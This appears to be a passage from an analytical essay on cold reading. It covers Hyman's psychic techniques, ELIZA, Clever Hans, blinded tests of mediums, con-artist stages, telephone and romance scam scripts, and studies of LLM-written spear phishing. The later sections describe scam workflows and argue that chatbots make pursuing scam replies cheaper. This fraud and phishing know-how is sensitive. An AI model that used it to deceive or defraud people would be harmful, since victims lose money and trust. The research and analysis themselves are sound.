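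The most impressive material in a reading is often what the client has said. Hyman tells the reader to stop whenever the client wants to talk, nod as if she already knew what he is saying, and bring it up again later in different words. Changing the subject before then makes it harder for him to remember where it came from. Hyman once watched a woman have her tea leaves read. She did 75 per cent of the talking, but afterwards insisted that she had not said a word and praised the reader for telling her what she had told the reader. This is a single, unusually striking anecdote, so it doesn't show how often people forget to that extent.

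### A reading line by line

In this invented example, the client is a man of about fifty who comes on a Tuesday afternoon, wearing a well-ironed shirt with worn cuffs.

| The reader's line | The client's reaction | What the line draws on |
|---|---|---|
| "People rely on you to be calm, but you aren't always calm inside." | Nods slightly | Generic knowledge: a rainbow ruse that fits nearly everyone |
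| "There's been a change at work, for you or someone close to you." | Looks up | Observation (he is free on a Tuesday) and generic knowledge of what worries men of his age |
| "And it wasn't your decision, was it?" | "No. They shut the depot in March." | Feedback: he looked up, so she stays with work and fishes |
| "Your wife has taken it hard." | Frowns. "She's been fine, actually." | Observation (a wedding ring) and generic knowledge: a miss |
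| "She lets you think so. She's being strong for you." | "Maybe." | Feedback: the frown tells her to change what she meant |
| "You gave that place a good part of your life." | "Twenty-two years." | Feedback, and generic knowledge of how men of fifty feel about old jobs |
| Ten minutes later: "I see a locked gate in early spring, and twenty years or more behind it." | "How could you know that?" | Feedback: the depot, the month and the years are all his |

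The reader guessed that the client had a job, a wife and a long career, which are safe guesses about a man of his age with a wedding ring. The client himself supplied every fact that astonishes him at the end. The reader's one mistake did her no harm, because he cannot check what his wife hides from him.

### How many reactions it takes

A cold reader who knows what people usually worry about needs to ask fewer questions, and we can calculate how many fewer. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question gives one bit of information when both answers are equally likely, so each bit halves the number of possibilities.

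Suppose that every client has one of eight equally common worries, such as money, love, health or a court case. A reader who knows only this needs three bits of information to identify a client's worry. She brings up four of the worries together and watches whether he reacts, which narrows the list to four. A second reaction narrows it to two and a third to one, provided she never misreads him.

Now suppose she has studied the surveys, and knows that among clients like this one the worries have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, with 1/64 for each of the other four. She should name them in order of likelihood, which is roughly what Roe and Roxburgh say that readers do. Half the time the first reaction settles it, a quarter of the time she needs two, and so on, up to six for the rarest four. On average she needs

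(1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/16 × 4) + (4 × 1/64 × 6) = 2

reactions. Her knowledge of people in general has reduced the uncertainty from three bits to two before the client has moved a muscle. One client in 16 has a rare worry and takes six reactions, twice as many as he would have taken from a reader who knew nothing.

Real reactions are harder to read. If the reader interprets each one correctly 80 per cent of the time, a reaction no longer gives her a whole bit. What she loses is the uncertainty about whether she has read it correctly:

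1 − (0.8 × log₂ 1/0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 1/0.2) ≈ 0.28 bits

She needs at least about eleven such reactions to be nearly sure of three bits, and about seven to be nearly sure of two. This assumes that her errors are independent. A client who fidgets throughout because his back hurts may mislead her in the same way every time, in which case watching him for longer won't help.

A cold reader doesn't have to be sure of the client's worry. If there are eight equally likely worries and she reads each reaction correctly 80 per cent of the time, three reactions will lead her to the right worry 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent, of the time. A reader who knows that half of such clients worry about money can say "money" without looking at the client and be right 50 per cent of the time, so in this example generic knowledge is almost as accurate as three reactions that she might misread.

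A wrong guess also gives the cold reader useful information, though she loses a little credibility with the client. When "yes" and "no" are equally likely, she learns as much from either answer.

The same arithmetic shows why readers encourage clients to talk. The man in the invented reading told the reader that the depot had shut in March. If every month was equally likely, the word "March" gave her log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. She would have needed at least 13 nods and frowns to learn the month.

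### A program that gives the user's words back

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a conversation program called ELIZA. Its best-known version, Doctor, imitates a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who often replied to patients by paraphrasing what they had said. Hyman calls it a primitive cold reader.

Doctor finds keywords and patterns in what the user types and rearranges the words by rule, without understanding the sentences. If somebody types that her boyfriend made her come, the program changes "my" to "your" and "me" to "you" and returns the sentence as a question. When it finds no usable pattern, it either prints a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returns to something from earlier in the conversation. In the exchange that Hyman reprints, a young woman's last word is "Bullies". The program had no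 rule for that word, so it went back to an old sentence and printed what looks like a therapist's insight, a question about whether bullies had anything to do with her boyfriend having made her come.

Hyman says, without giving numbers, that people became emotionally involved with the program even after learning how simple it was, and that many refused to believe that no sympathetic human was typing the replies.

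Doctor stores only a few of the user's phrases. It doesn't estimate her age or mood, or use the phrases to predict how she will respond, so it has no individual model in the sense used here. Its generic model contains little beyond what Weizenbaum knew about people when he wrote the rules. It still gives users more than Garfinkel's random counsellor did, because its replies are about what they have just said.

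But Doctor cannot notice a frown and change course, as the reader did in the invented dialogue. It uses the user's words to form its next sentence without detecting whether its last one went well. Like Garfinkel's counsellor, it can make someone feel understood but can't steer them towards a particular decision.

### Whether the reader ends up with a model of the client

The skilled reader Hyman describes seems to build a model of the individual client. She forms tentative hypotheses about what is bothering him, tests them by touching on one kind of problem after another, and adjusts them when she sees his reactions. Hyman did the same in his own reading for the woman who said "That's my son!" From that one reply, he correctly guessed that she had doubts about her son's change of career. He then got her to agree that it was too late to go back and that she should help her son succeed. He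 had kept a fact about her and used it to choose remarks he had not yet tried on her, which is enough for a model under the working definition. It was a thin model, though, because most of it was general knowledge about mothers.

Some parts of a cold reading don't require predicting how the client will react. Stock phrases are the same for everybody, and repeating what a client has said requires only memory. Hyman noticed that Dion's readings seemed different from each other but all followed one underlying script, and he said on television that he could probably write a computer program to do what Dion did. The Italian edition of Hyman's manual has an appendix by Giacomo De Carlo describing a cold-reading program. A script like Dion's can branch on the client's replies without storing anything that would predict the client's response to a new remark.

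Hyman thinks most working psychics are "shut-eyes", people who believe in their own powers and don't deliberately use feedback from clients. They may still respond to it without noticing, and he expects anyone who gives enough readings to improve. This improvement would come from a form of training feedback, which can make a reader better at pleasing clients without teaching her why her readings work.

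A cold reader can also learn something false from clients' reactions. As a young palm reader, Hyman came to believe in palmistry because his clients kept telling him how accurate he was. Stanley Jaks, a fellow performer, suggested that he tell a few of them the opposite of what their lines meant. Those readings were just as successful. His clients' praise had never depended on the lines, so he couldn't use it to judge whether the lines meant anything.

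A client's satisfaction doesn't show whether the reader had a model of him. The files that professionals kept on regular clients are more suggestive. The former medium M. L. Keene described how mediums kept files on their sitters and exchanged them with each other. Roe and Roxburgh report that in these files a cross beside a name meant that the person was dead, a circle that he was alive, and a heart that the sitter had been in love with him. Each file was an explicit model of an individual sitter, and it let one medium use what another had learned in a cold reading to give a hot reading. Mediums found it worthwhile to read the file first even though they could see and hear the sitter.

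## Tests that hide the client's reactions

A screen that keeps a cold reader from seeing or hearing her client can show how much she depends on his reactions. If she needs his nods and replies to find out what troubles him, she should no longer be able to do so. Her stock statements should please him as much as before, since they never depended on his reactions. The classic experiment of this kind tested a horse, Clever Hans.

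### Clever Hans

In 1904 a horse called Hans drew crowds to a courtyard in Berlin. He tapped out answers with his right forefoot and seemed able to add, read, spell and name musical notes. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught Hans these skills. Hans also answered other people when von Osten was away, so deliberate signals from his owner could not fully explain his answers.

In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes asking the horse two sets of questions, one where the questioner knew the answer and one where he did not. For the sums, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so only Hans could have known the total.

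| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89 per cent of the trials in which he could see the questioner, and in 6 per cent of those in which he certainly could not. He strained so hard to see past the blinders that Pfungst had to class some trials as doubtful. With smaller blinders there were many more doubtful trials, and Hans got 72 per cent of them right. Von Osten counted these as trials in which the horse couldn't see. Counted that way, Hans would have kept his reputation, because he would have seemed to be right about 53 per cent of the time without seeing anyone.

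The horse, Hans, was watching the questioner's head. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof, and he began to tap. When he reached the right number, they relaxed and their heads jerked up slightly, and he stopped. They didn't know they were making either movement. Once Pfungst knew the signals, he could get any answer he liked. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent over until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14 times. Even without a question, Hans would start tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note.

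Hans did not need to understand arithmetic or have a model of the questioner. He could start tapping when the questioner leaned forward and stop when the questioner's head came up, and this worked with nearly anyone who knew the answer.

People can do the same. Pfungst took the horse's part with 25 volunteers, tapping with his hand while each thought of a number. All but two made the same jerk of the head, usually of less than a millimetre. In another series, he guessed which of four or six ideas, such as "up" or "no", a person had in mind. He was right in 73 per cent of 350 trials, compared with 25 per cent at best for random guessing.

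Stage performers had been using this skill for decades as muscle reading, a term the neurologist George Beard coined in the 1870s. A spectator hides a pin somewhere in the theatre, and the performer walks about holding the spectator's wrist. The spectator's muscles resist slightly when they go the wrong way and give when they go the right way, so he unknowingly guides the performer to the pin. Some performers could find it without touching the spectator.

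A muscle reader and Hans the horse both have an easier job than a fortune-teller, because they only have to notice when to stop. The pin is somewhere in the room, and Hans will eventually reach the right number if he keeps tapping. A fortune-teller must think of the client's problem before the client can react to it. Her success is also harder to score, because anyone can count taps, but usually only the client can say whether a reading fits.

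### Mediums behind a screen

Gary Schwartz, a psychologist at the University of Arizona, tested several well-known American mediums, including the television performer John Edward. *A Critique of Schwartz et al.'s After-Death Communication Studies* (Wiseman and O'Keeffe, 2001) describes his first two published experiments. In the first, an opaque screen hid the sitter (the medium's client), but she answered the medium's questions aloud with "yes" or "no". Five mediums gave readings to one woman, and two of the five also gave readings to a second woman. Some months later, the women scored every statement from −3 (definitely wrong) to +3 (definitely right). The first woman gave the top score to 83 per cent of the statements, and the second gave it to 77 per cent.

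In the second experiment, the first woman sat six feet behind two of the mediums with no screen between them. She kept silent for the first part of each reading and answered yes or no in the second. She gave the top score to 82 per cent of the statements.

To test how well people could guess, Schwartz's team turned 70 statements from the first woman's readings into questions, such as "Who loved to dance?", and gave them to 68 students with her photograph. The students got 36 per cent right. Wiseman and O'Keeffe compare this to drawing a target around an arrow after it has landed and then asking other archers to hit the bullseye. A medium who said that the woman's son was good with his hands would score if the woman could remember him building a model aeroplane, but a student had to identify the son as the person who was good with his hands.

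They also object that a spoken "yes" reveals the speaker's sex and rough age, among other things. A woman's tearful "yes" to a question about a man suggests she has lost a father or son rather than an uncle she hardly knew.

*How Not to Test Mediums* (Hyman, 2003) shows how much freedom the sitters had in scoring. One medium spoke of a father figure, the month of May and a "Big H" with an N sound in it. The sitter recognised her late husband Henry, a big man who had died in May. Hyman found that the description also fitted his own father, who was large, was called Hyman and, like everyone else, had experienced something in May. Schwartz multiplied the probabilities of such matches together and in one case got odds of one in 2.6 trillion. But any set of matches picked out afterwards looks that unlikely, including the one Hyman found for his father.

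Schwartz answered that sceptics ought to show that a cold reader could do as well under the same conditions. Hyman replied that they had no obligation to do this until Schwartz had sound data. In a response, Schwartz (2003) suggested that Hyman was systematically ignoring important facts about the research. Hyman was right about the burden of proof, but Schwartz's proposed experiment would still be worth doing because it would measure how well cold readers can do without feedback.

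### Why sitters must rate other people's readings

Suppose every statement a medium makes is true of 80 per cent of people. Her sitters will rate her about 80 per cent accurate, with or without a screen. If they also rate readings meant for other people, called decoys, they will find those about 80 per cent accurate too. Only statements that fit the intended sitter better than they fit others can raise her score above that of the decoys.

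Schwartz, Russek and Barentsen (2002), in *Accuracy and Replicability of Anomalous Information Retrieval*, used this comparison with three mediums and five women. A floor-to-ceiling screen hid each woman, who said nothing while the medium talked for ten minutes. The women gave the top score to 40 per cent of the items in their own readings and 25 per cent of those in the other readings. The three experimenters scored all the readings as if they applied to themselves, and also gave the top score to 25 per cent of the items. So most of the apparent accuracy also appeared when people scored readings meant for someone else.

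The researchers took the remaining 15 percentage points as support for life after death. However, each woman had heard her own reading from behind the screen, so she knew which one was hers. People rate a stock personality sketch more highly when they believe it is about them, as Snyder showed with birth dates. They may well also search their memories harder for a match, such as a grandmother's friend called Margaret. Sitters must therefore rate their own reading and the decoys without knowing which is which.

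Schwartz and colleagues reply that bias cannot explain the more specific hits. One medium described a grandmother who had brought daisies to the wedding of the sitter's mother and had owned two large poodles, one black and one white. Schwartz later asked more than 2,000 people about the daisies, and only two said the same of their own grandmothers. This is an odd coincidence, but the researchers chose it after seeing which of 528 items had matched. To judge how surprising it is, one would need to know how often at least one of 528 items matches that well.

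Schwartz's team next ran a test in which the sitters did not know which reading was theirs. By Hyman's account, the medium Laurie Campbell gave readings in Tucson for six people who were at home in different parts of the country. Neither she nor the experimenters with her knew the order of the sitters. Each sitter later received two transcripts by post, their own and a decoy. Four of the six chose their own, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in three. The sitters also did not find significantly more hits in their own readings, or more "dazzle shots", the researchers' name for details that made them say "wow".

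The researchers nevertheless called the result "breathtaking", because one sitter, George Dalzell, had found nine dazzle shots in his own transcript and none in the decoy. Campbell had seemed to do very well for him once before. Hyman points out that Dalzell's transcript began with a male presence and the decoy with a woman's energy. Dalzell was hoping to hear from his late partner, Michael, so he had a reason to prefer the transcript that began with a male, and once he had chosen it he could find matches in it. His dazzle shots included "George" and "Bob or Robert", but the reading contained at least 27 names, and the name Michael appeared only in the decoy.

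### Separate rooms and unlabelled statements

The most thoroughly documented of these tests took place at the University of Hertfordshire. *Testing alleged mediumship* (O'Keeffe and Wiseman, 2005) reports that it gave no support to the mediums' claims, and *Assessing the Content of Advice from Practitioners Claiming Paranormal Ability* (O'Keeffe, 2004) gives the details. Five mediums certified by the Spiritualists' National Union each gave readings for the same five men. The medium and the sitter were in separate soundproofed rooms, and the sitter wore headphones and could listen to music. The experimenter looking after the medium did not know which man had come, and communicated with the experimenter looking after the sitters only by coded text message.

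All five sitters were between 25 and 30. In an earlier test, O'Keeffe had asked a psychic to describe five men from personal objects, and nearly all of them ranked the only reading that mentioned a "lady" last. If one sitter had been a woman of seventy, one lucky word could have helped her pick out her own reading. O'Keeffe also varied the order of the sitters from day to day, because a medium who mentions a big lunch gives afternoon sitters a clue about which reading is theirs.

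The researchers divided the 25 readings into 1,165 statements. Each man rated how well every statement applied to him on a seven-point scale, without knowing whom it was for. The men's ratings of their own readings added up to 4,130 points. The expected total from pairing readings and sitters at random was 4,238. About 70 per cent of random pairings would have done at least as well as the real one, and none of the five mediums beat chance individually.

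The ratings also show why decoys are necessary. The first sitter gave one medium's reading for the fourth sitter an average of 5.5 out of 7, but the man it was meant for gave it only 3.3. If the first sitter had heard the same words from her in a private reading, he would probably have thought her gifted. Even with no contact between medium and sitter, some statements scored well whoever they were meant for, according to the British Psychological Society. These tended to be general, such as one about a male relative.

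Julie Beischel, who has run many of the later tests, thinks the choice of medium matters a great deal. *Talking to the Dead* (Beischel, 2007) describes a screening process that takes several months and includes test readings. Such screening is a fair way to look for a rare ability, and it doesn't inflate the results as long as the final experiment uses new readings. Some mediums say laboratory restrictions hinder them, although those at Hertfordshire had agreed to the procedure in advance.

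Some blinded tests have found an effect. Psi Encyclopedia's *Gary Schwartz* describes a 2007 experiment in which eight bereaved students each rated two transcripts, one meant for them and one decoy, without knowing which was which. The intended readings scored significantly higher (p = 0.007). The Skeptic's Dictionary gives the averages as 3.6 and 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 6, and objects that the students weren't trained to judge whether a reading contained enough correct information to indicate communication with the dead. Their lack of training is a good reason not to take a score of 3.6 literally, but it doesn't explain the difference in scores, because the students used the same scale for both transcripts.

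*Anomalous information reception by research mediums under blinded conditions II* (Beischel et al., 2015) reports a larger study, which used telephone readings. For 58 choices between an intended reading and a decoy, the p-value was 0.01. That corresponds to about 38 correct choices, compared with the 29 expected from guessing. Beischel and colleagues conclude that the information most likely came from a "non-local source", because they had eliminated the normal ones.

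*Controlled Experiments involving Anomalous Information Reception with Mediums* (Silva and Moreira-Almeida, 2023) compares seven of the more rigorous studies and describes recent findings as conflicting. Pooling 18 experiments from 14 papers gives a success rate 18 percentage points above chance, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12 to 25. That is like choosing the right reading out of two about 68 per cent of the time. Two statistical tests found no sign that unpublished failures explained this result.

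Pooling the experiments can't correct a flaw that several of them share, and an experimenter may not notice a leak of information. When Pfungst tested Hans on the calendar, the horse named the right weekday for four dates out of 14, although the questioner didn't know the answers. The stable keeper, who was standing there, knew all four. In the Campbell experiment, a coordinator who knew who the sitter was telephoned both sitter and medium just before each reading. Even a first name would help a medium, since a woman named Ethel probably died older than one named Tracy. An undetected leak of this sort is more likely than messages from the dead to explain the results. The effect is modest in any case, since at 68 per cent a sitter would still choose a stranger's reading about one time in three.

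### Separating observation from feedback

These tests can't show how much a cold reader gains from feedback alone. A medium in a soundproofed room loses the client's reactions, but she also loses his age, sex, clothes and accent, from which a cold reader infers a good deal before the client reacts. The mediums' scores fell from about 80 per cent with spoken replies to 40 per cent with silent sitters, but the fall can't be attributed to lost feedback alone, because the sitters and the scoring procedure also changed, and the new sitters were told to score conservatively.

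A comparison of the same performers with and without feedback would be better. Schwartz and colleagues collected the material for such a comparison in their experiment with the five women. After each silent period, the medium had ten minutes to ask yes-or-no questions, and the sitter nodded or shook her head while an experimenter spoke the answer. The researchers reported results only for the silent periods.

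Campbell's first reading for Dalzell comes close to such a comparison. In *Evidence of Information Retrieval between Two Mediums*, Schwartz and Russek list the names she gave at three stages: before the telephone call, while the line was muted so that he couldn't hear her, and during open conversation. Dalzell gave the top rating to four of the nine names from before the call, five of the eight from the muted period, and seven of the nine from the conversation. Five of those seven were names she had already given, so the higher proportion doesn't show that feedback helped. Of the four new names in the conversation, he gave the top rating to two. The numbers are very small, and Dalzell knew that the reading was his.

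A better experiment would recruit people who admit to being cold readers and assign clients to them at random in four conditions.

| | The reader gets no reactions | The reader gets live reactions |
|---|---|---|
| **She knows nothing about the client** | Generic statements only | Generic statements and feedback |
| **She has a photograph of him** | Generic statements and observation | All three |

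A photograph of the client, taken beforehand, would let the reader study his appearance without seeing him react. The client would then listen over a one-way line and press one of two buttons to light a green or red lamp in front of her, giving her his live reactions without her seeing or hearing him.

A client who has heard his reading will recognise it later, so he can't judge it blind. Somebody who knows him well, such as his wife, could judge it instead. She would read his transcript and four from clients of the same sex and similar age in the same condition, and pick the one that described him. By guessing, she would be right 20 per cent of the time. If feedback raised that to 40 per cent, researchers would need about 80 clients in each condition to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The client's own rating would still be useful as a measure of his satisfaction.

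For some clients, the lamps should replay somebody else's button presses. If those readings did as well as the ones that used the client's own presses, the lamps would only have made the reader more confident. For other clients, the lamps should switch off halfway through, to show whether the reader had built a model of her client or had only been reacting to him. The judges would then see only the second half of the reading, without anything repeated from the first.

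## Scripted cons and mass phishing

A swindler who emails a million strangers must choose her words before anyone can react to them, like a cold reader in an experiment where a screen hides the client's reactions. She gets her first reactions when somebody replies, clicks a link or stays on the phone, and even then she may be following a script that someone else wrote. Such frauds show how much a swindler can achieve with generic knowledge and self-selection, and when she starts to need information about the particular victim.

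### Why scam emails are implausible

People who send emails offering a share of stolen riches often say they are writing from Nigeria. StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) points out that this is odd, since everyone knows about Nigerian scams and the senders don't mind lying about other things.

In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, Herley explains the absurd stories in scam emails by the effort of handling replies. A swindler can send a million emails for almost nothing, but she has to correspond with everyone who answers, and many of them see through the story before they pay. Herley compares her problem to that of a doctor with an imperfect test. The people she pursues are true positives if they pay and false positives if they don't. An absurd story puts off nearly everybody who would have become suspicious later, so the people who reply have selected themselves as promising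 victims.

Suppose a swindler emails a million people, 1,000 of whom would each pay her $2,000 if she pursued them. Pursuing a reply costs her $40 in labour. A plausible email draws replies from 500 of the 1,000 and from 2 per cent of everyone else. An implausible one draws replies from 300 of the 1,000 and from 0.01 per cent of everyone else.

| | Plausible email | Implausible email |
|---|---|---|
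| Replies from people who would pay | 500 | 300 |
| Replies from people who would not | 19,980 | 100 |
| Income | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |
| Cost at $40 a reply | $819,200 | $16,000 |
| **Profit at $40 a reply** | **$180,800** | **$584,000** |
| **Profit at $0.50 a reply** | **$989,760** | **$599,800** |

At $40 a reply, the implausible email loses her 200 victims, worth $400,000, but saves her about $803,000 in correspondence.

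This matters more as victims become rarer. If only 100 of the million people would pay and the response rates stayed the same, the plausible email would lose about $702,000, while the implausible one would still earn about $55,000. Herley calculates that when victims become ten times rarer, a swindler may find only a thousandth as many, because only the likeliest are profitable to pursue. She also has trouble learning who is likely to pay, because she would have to find many victims to learn it.

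Bitdefender's *The more ridiculous the Nigerian scam* quotes Herley's claim that a less outlandish email would almost certainly attract more people who would pay, yet earn less overall. As an account of incentives, this is reasonable if answering replies takes a lot of work, but it doesn't show that swindlers mention Nigeria for this reason. Some live there, and others may copy an email that has made money for somebody else. They could arrive at the most profitable wording this way without ever thinking about false positives.

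The implausible email also loses its advantage when replies become cheap. In the example, the two emails earn the same when each reply costs about $20, but the plausible one earns far more when each costs 50 cents. So a swindler who lets a chatbot answer her mail has much less reason to put people off with an absurd story.

The swindler can still filter people out, but she can do it later, by their reactions in conversation, instead of using an absurd email to make victims select themselves. Suppose the chatbot talks to all 20,480 people who answered the plausible email, at 50 cents each. It drops 95 per cent of those who would not pay and passes everyone else to a human, at $40 each. The swindler keeps all 500 victims and makes about $930,000.

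### The stages of a con

Swindlers worked in fixed stages long before email. In *The Big Con*, Maurer (1940) describes the elaborate frauds of the American underworld in the early twentieth century. Maurer, a linguist who studied criminals' slang, got his facts from professional con men. The con men had a name for each stage, and *Con artist terminology* (2021) lists these names in order: the play, the rope, the tale, the convincer, the breakdown, the send, the touch, the blow-off and the fix.

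In a typical con, a swindler called the roper made friends with a man with money and brought him to a partner, the inside man. The partner told him about a dishonest way to get rich (the tale), such as betting on horse races after the swindlers had learned the result. They let him win (the convincer), found out how much he could raise (the breakdown) and sent him home to fetch it (the send). Then they took it all (the touch), got rid of him (the blow-off) and made sure the police took no interest (the fix). To stage this, they fitted out empty offices as betting shops and filled them with dozens of con men who were between jobs.

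Hardly anything in this plan depends on who the victim is. For the breakdown, the con men do need to know how much more money he can bring, but he has just won some and has every reason to tell them.

The dishonest scheme also filters the victims. A man who refuses to cheat drops out before the swindlers have spent much on him, and one who accepts can hardly go to the police without admitting what he tried to do. Maurer repeats a maxim that con men had an obvious reason to believe, that you can't cheat an honest man. It is false as a general rule, since many victims of modern fraud think they are helping the police or sending money to someone they love.

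Some victims complain anyway. *On Cooling the Mark Out*, by the sociologist Goffman (1952), describes an extra stage in which one of the con men stays behind to console the victim, or "mark". In Goffman's view, the victim is angry about his damaged self-image as well as the money. He thought of himself as shrewd, and the con encouraged him to think so until he dropped the excuses that usually protect people from failure. Now he has proved to himself that he is easy to fool. The man who stays behind offers him another way to see himself, for instance as someone who has learned an expensive lesson, so that he can go home quietly.

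The swindlers add this stage to the script only if the victim looks likely to make trouble, so they have to watch how he reacts. But they can base what they say to him on a general idea of how American men felt about being good at business. Goffman also finds this stage in ordinary life, such as at a department store's complaints desk, where the staff also have to calm strangers.

### Telephone scripts

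In *An analysis of scam baiting calls*, Wood, Kepkowski and colleagues (2023) looked for stages in 341 telephone scams, about 90 hours of conversation. Victims seldom record their calls, so the researchers used videos by scam baiters, who pretend to be victims and publish the calls. In most of the calls, the scammer claimed that the victim's social security number was linked to a crime, that a company owed them a refund, or that someone had hacked their computer.

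The researchers first used a program to sort everything the swindlers said into 50 topics, such as legal threats or gift cards. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which treats each call as a series of stages that nobody can observe directly. The model uses the order of the topics to estimate which topics belong to each stage and how likely one stage is to follow another. It divided the social security calls into 11 stages, the refund calls into nine and the computer-support calls into seven. The sequences matched what the researchers had noticed when they read the transcripts.

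In a social security call, for example, the caller usually starts by claiming to be an official. He describes an investigation into serious crimes, says he wants to prove the victim innocent, and asks for a fee to settle the matter at once. The openings varied so little that another program could identify the type of scam with 80 to 90 per cent accuracy from a single remark, and 92 to 98 per cent from five or six.

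The statistical model used only the swindlers' side of the calls, so it shows the order of the stages but not what prompted callers to move from one to the next. Wood and colleagues read the transcripts to find that out. If the victim asked questions, callers often put him off or talked over him. Once he had installed software that gave them control of his computer, or had confirmed his bank details, they sometimes handed him to a "supervisor". If a call dragged on without a payment, they might end it and ring again another day.

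The calls became less predictable towards the end. Wood and colleagues suggest that callers were by then adapting their instructions to the victim's circumstances. A caller who wants a victim to buy gift cards needs to know where the victim is and how he will get to a shop. But fewer recordings reached the later stages, which makes any pattern there harder to find. The baiters were also trying to draw the callers off their scripts, and often got them to chat at length about nothing in particular, so calls to frightened victims would probably have followed the script more closely.

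### Romance and investment fraud

A telephone scam may be over in an hour, but romance-baiting takes weeks or months. The swindler befriends or courts someone by text message, then steers the victim towards a fake investment platform. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations in Southeast Asia, and five victims, for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). Most of the 115 low-level workers were trafficking survivors whose bosses had forced them to run the scams under threat of violence.

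The researchers divide the scam into three stages, called the hook, the line and the sinker. In the hook, workers send large numbers of messages, such as texts that appear to have gone to a wrong number, and question those who answer. In the line, they build trust. In the sinker, senior staff take the money. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff worked on the first two stages.

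Much of the work required little understanding of people. One survivor described copying and pasting from scripts. Training also covered how to give victims "emotional value", and the Enneagram, a popular scheme that sorts people into nine personality types. A cold reader would recognise this sorting as pigeon-holing. Another survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The job was chosen because most men wouldn't ask about its details and it made her seem not to need their money. Whoever designed the character relied on general knowledge of men, without knowing anything about the individual victims.

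In the first few conversations, the workers had to find out each person's name, age, job, city, family, hobbies, daily schedule and investing experience, and the team then decided whether to continue. This information was a crude but explicit model of the individual, because the team used it to predict whether the person would hand over money that nobody had yet asked for. The team didn't need the model to make contact, but wanted it before spending weeks on someone.

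The frauds share a pattern in how the swindlers respond to victims.

| Type of fraud | What the victim does | What the swindlers do next |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Asks questions or interrupts | Talk over him or put off the answer |
| Telephone | Gives them access to his computer | May pass him to a "supervisor" |
| Telephone | Hasn't paid after a long call | May ring again another day |
| Romance | Has little money, seldom replies or keeps doubting | Drop him |
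| Romance | Comes to trust the worker | Pass him to senior staff |
| Romance | Tries to withdraw his money | Invent a fee, a frozen account or a technical fault |
| Classic con | Threatens to complain | Leave someone behind to console him |

A worker can follow any of these rules by recognising what the victim has just done, without predicting anything about him, as Clever Hans did with only two such rules.

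In the romance scams, the staff stopped relying on scripts when they reached the sinker. Insiders said this stage required improvisation, close attention to the victim's emotions and quick answers when he resisted, so the bosses gave it only to their most skilled people. This suggests that individual knowledge and live feedback matter most when the swindlers ask for large sums. But the bosses had another reason to choose skilled people, since a mistake at that point would waste weeks of work. They evidently believed improvising worked better, but nobody has compared improvisers with workers who follow a script to the end, so we don't know how much it earned them.

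### Whether tailoring beats a template

Phishing is easier to study, because researchers can send thousands of harmless imitations and count the clicks. A phishing message is made to look trustworthy so that its recipient will open a link or reveal a password. Spear phishing uses a message tailored to one person or a small group.

In an early test, emails tailored by language models did no better than a good template. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which first appeared in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). The 101 participants, mostly students and others connected with universities, had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, and the researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. In the group that received an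 ordinary spam email, 12 per cent clicked the link. In another group, 54 per cent clicked after a program searched the web for information about each person and wrote them an individual email. When a human could correct the program's work, 56 per cent clicked.

Human experts also got 54 per cent, but they sent everyone in their group the same email, which offered students from any discipline the chance to work on a research project. The experts knew only what sort of people they were writing to, yet they did as well as a program that had looked up every recipient.

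With about 25 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show that the two methods are equally good. The true difference could easily be 25 percentage points in either direction. The template also suited an unusually uniform audience, and the researchers doubt that it would do as well with a more varied one. About a fifth of those in the experts' group who gave reasons said that personalisation had made them trust the email, although a group of 25 had received the same offer. Forer's students similarly believed that a personality sketch given to the whole class had been written for them individually.

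*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment with 7,741 employees of a German university, who knew that a phishing exercise was coming but not when. If an employee's email address led to public information on the web, small language models on the researchers' own computers wrote a profile and then a tailored email, at about three cents each. Roughly 10 per cent of recipients clicked in the tailored emails, compared with 3.9 per cent for two generic emails, so Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring almost tripled the click rate.

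However, most of the comparison is between different kinds of people. Most people who received a generic email had no public information about them online, and they clicked less. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have such information, which allows a fairer comparison. The click rates among emails that arrived were as follows:

| Public information about the recipient | Tailored email | Generic emails |
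|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% of 1,073 | 5.5% of 183 |
| Medium | 12.1% of 1,062 | 6.6% of 181 |
| A lot | 6.3% of 1,042 | 5.5% of 183 |
| **All three groups** | **10.4% of 3,177** | **5.9% of 547** |

Tailoring therefore raised the click rate by just under 80%, which is still far more than chance would explain. It made hardly any difference for the people the program had found the most about. Czybik and colleagues think the models paraphrased long profiles until the telling details were lost. But they measured how much of each profile survived in the email and found only slight differences between the groups, so this can hardly be the whole explanation. People with long academic profiles may also get so many conference invitations that one more doesn't interest them.

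Another weakness of the comparison is that the generic emails were about a password and a staff survey, while the tailored ones were mostly about conferences, collaborations and seminars. Some of the extra clicks may have come from a more attractive subject, which a template could also have offered. As with mediums, the remedy is to use decoys. If each employee received an email written for a colleague in the same department, with only the name changed, any remaining advantage of emails sent to their intended recipients would have to come from information about the individual.

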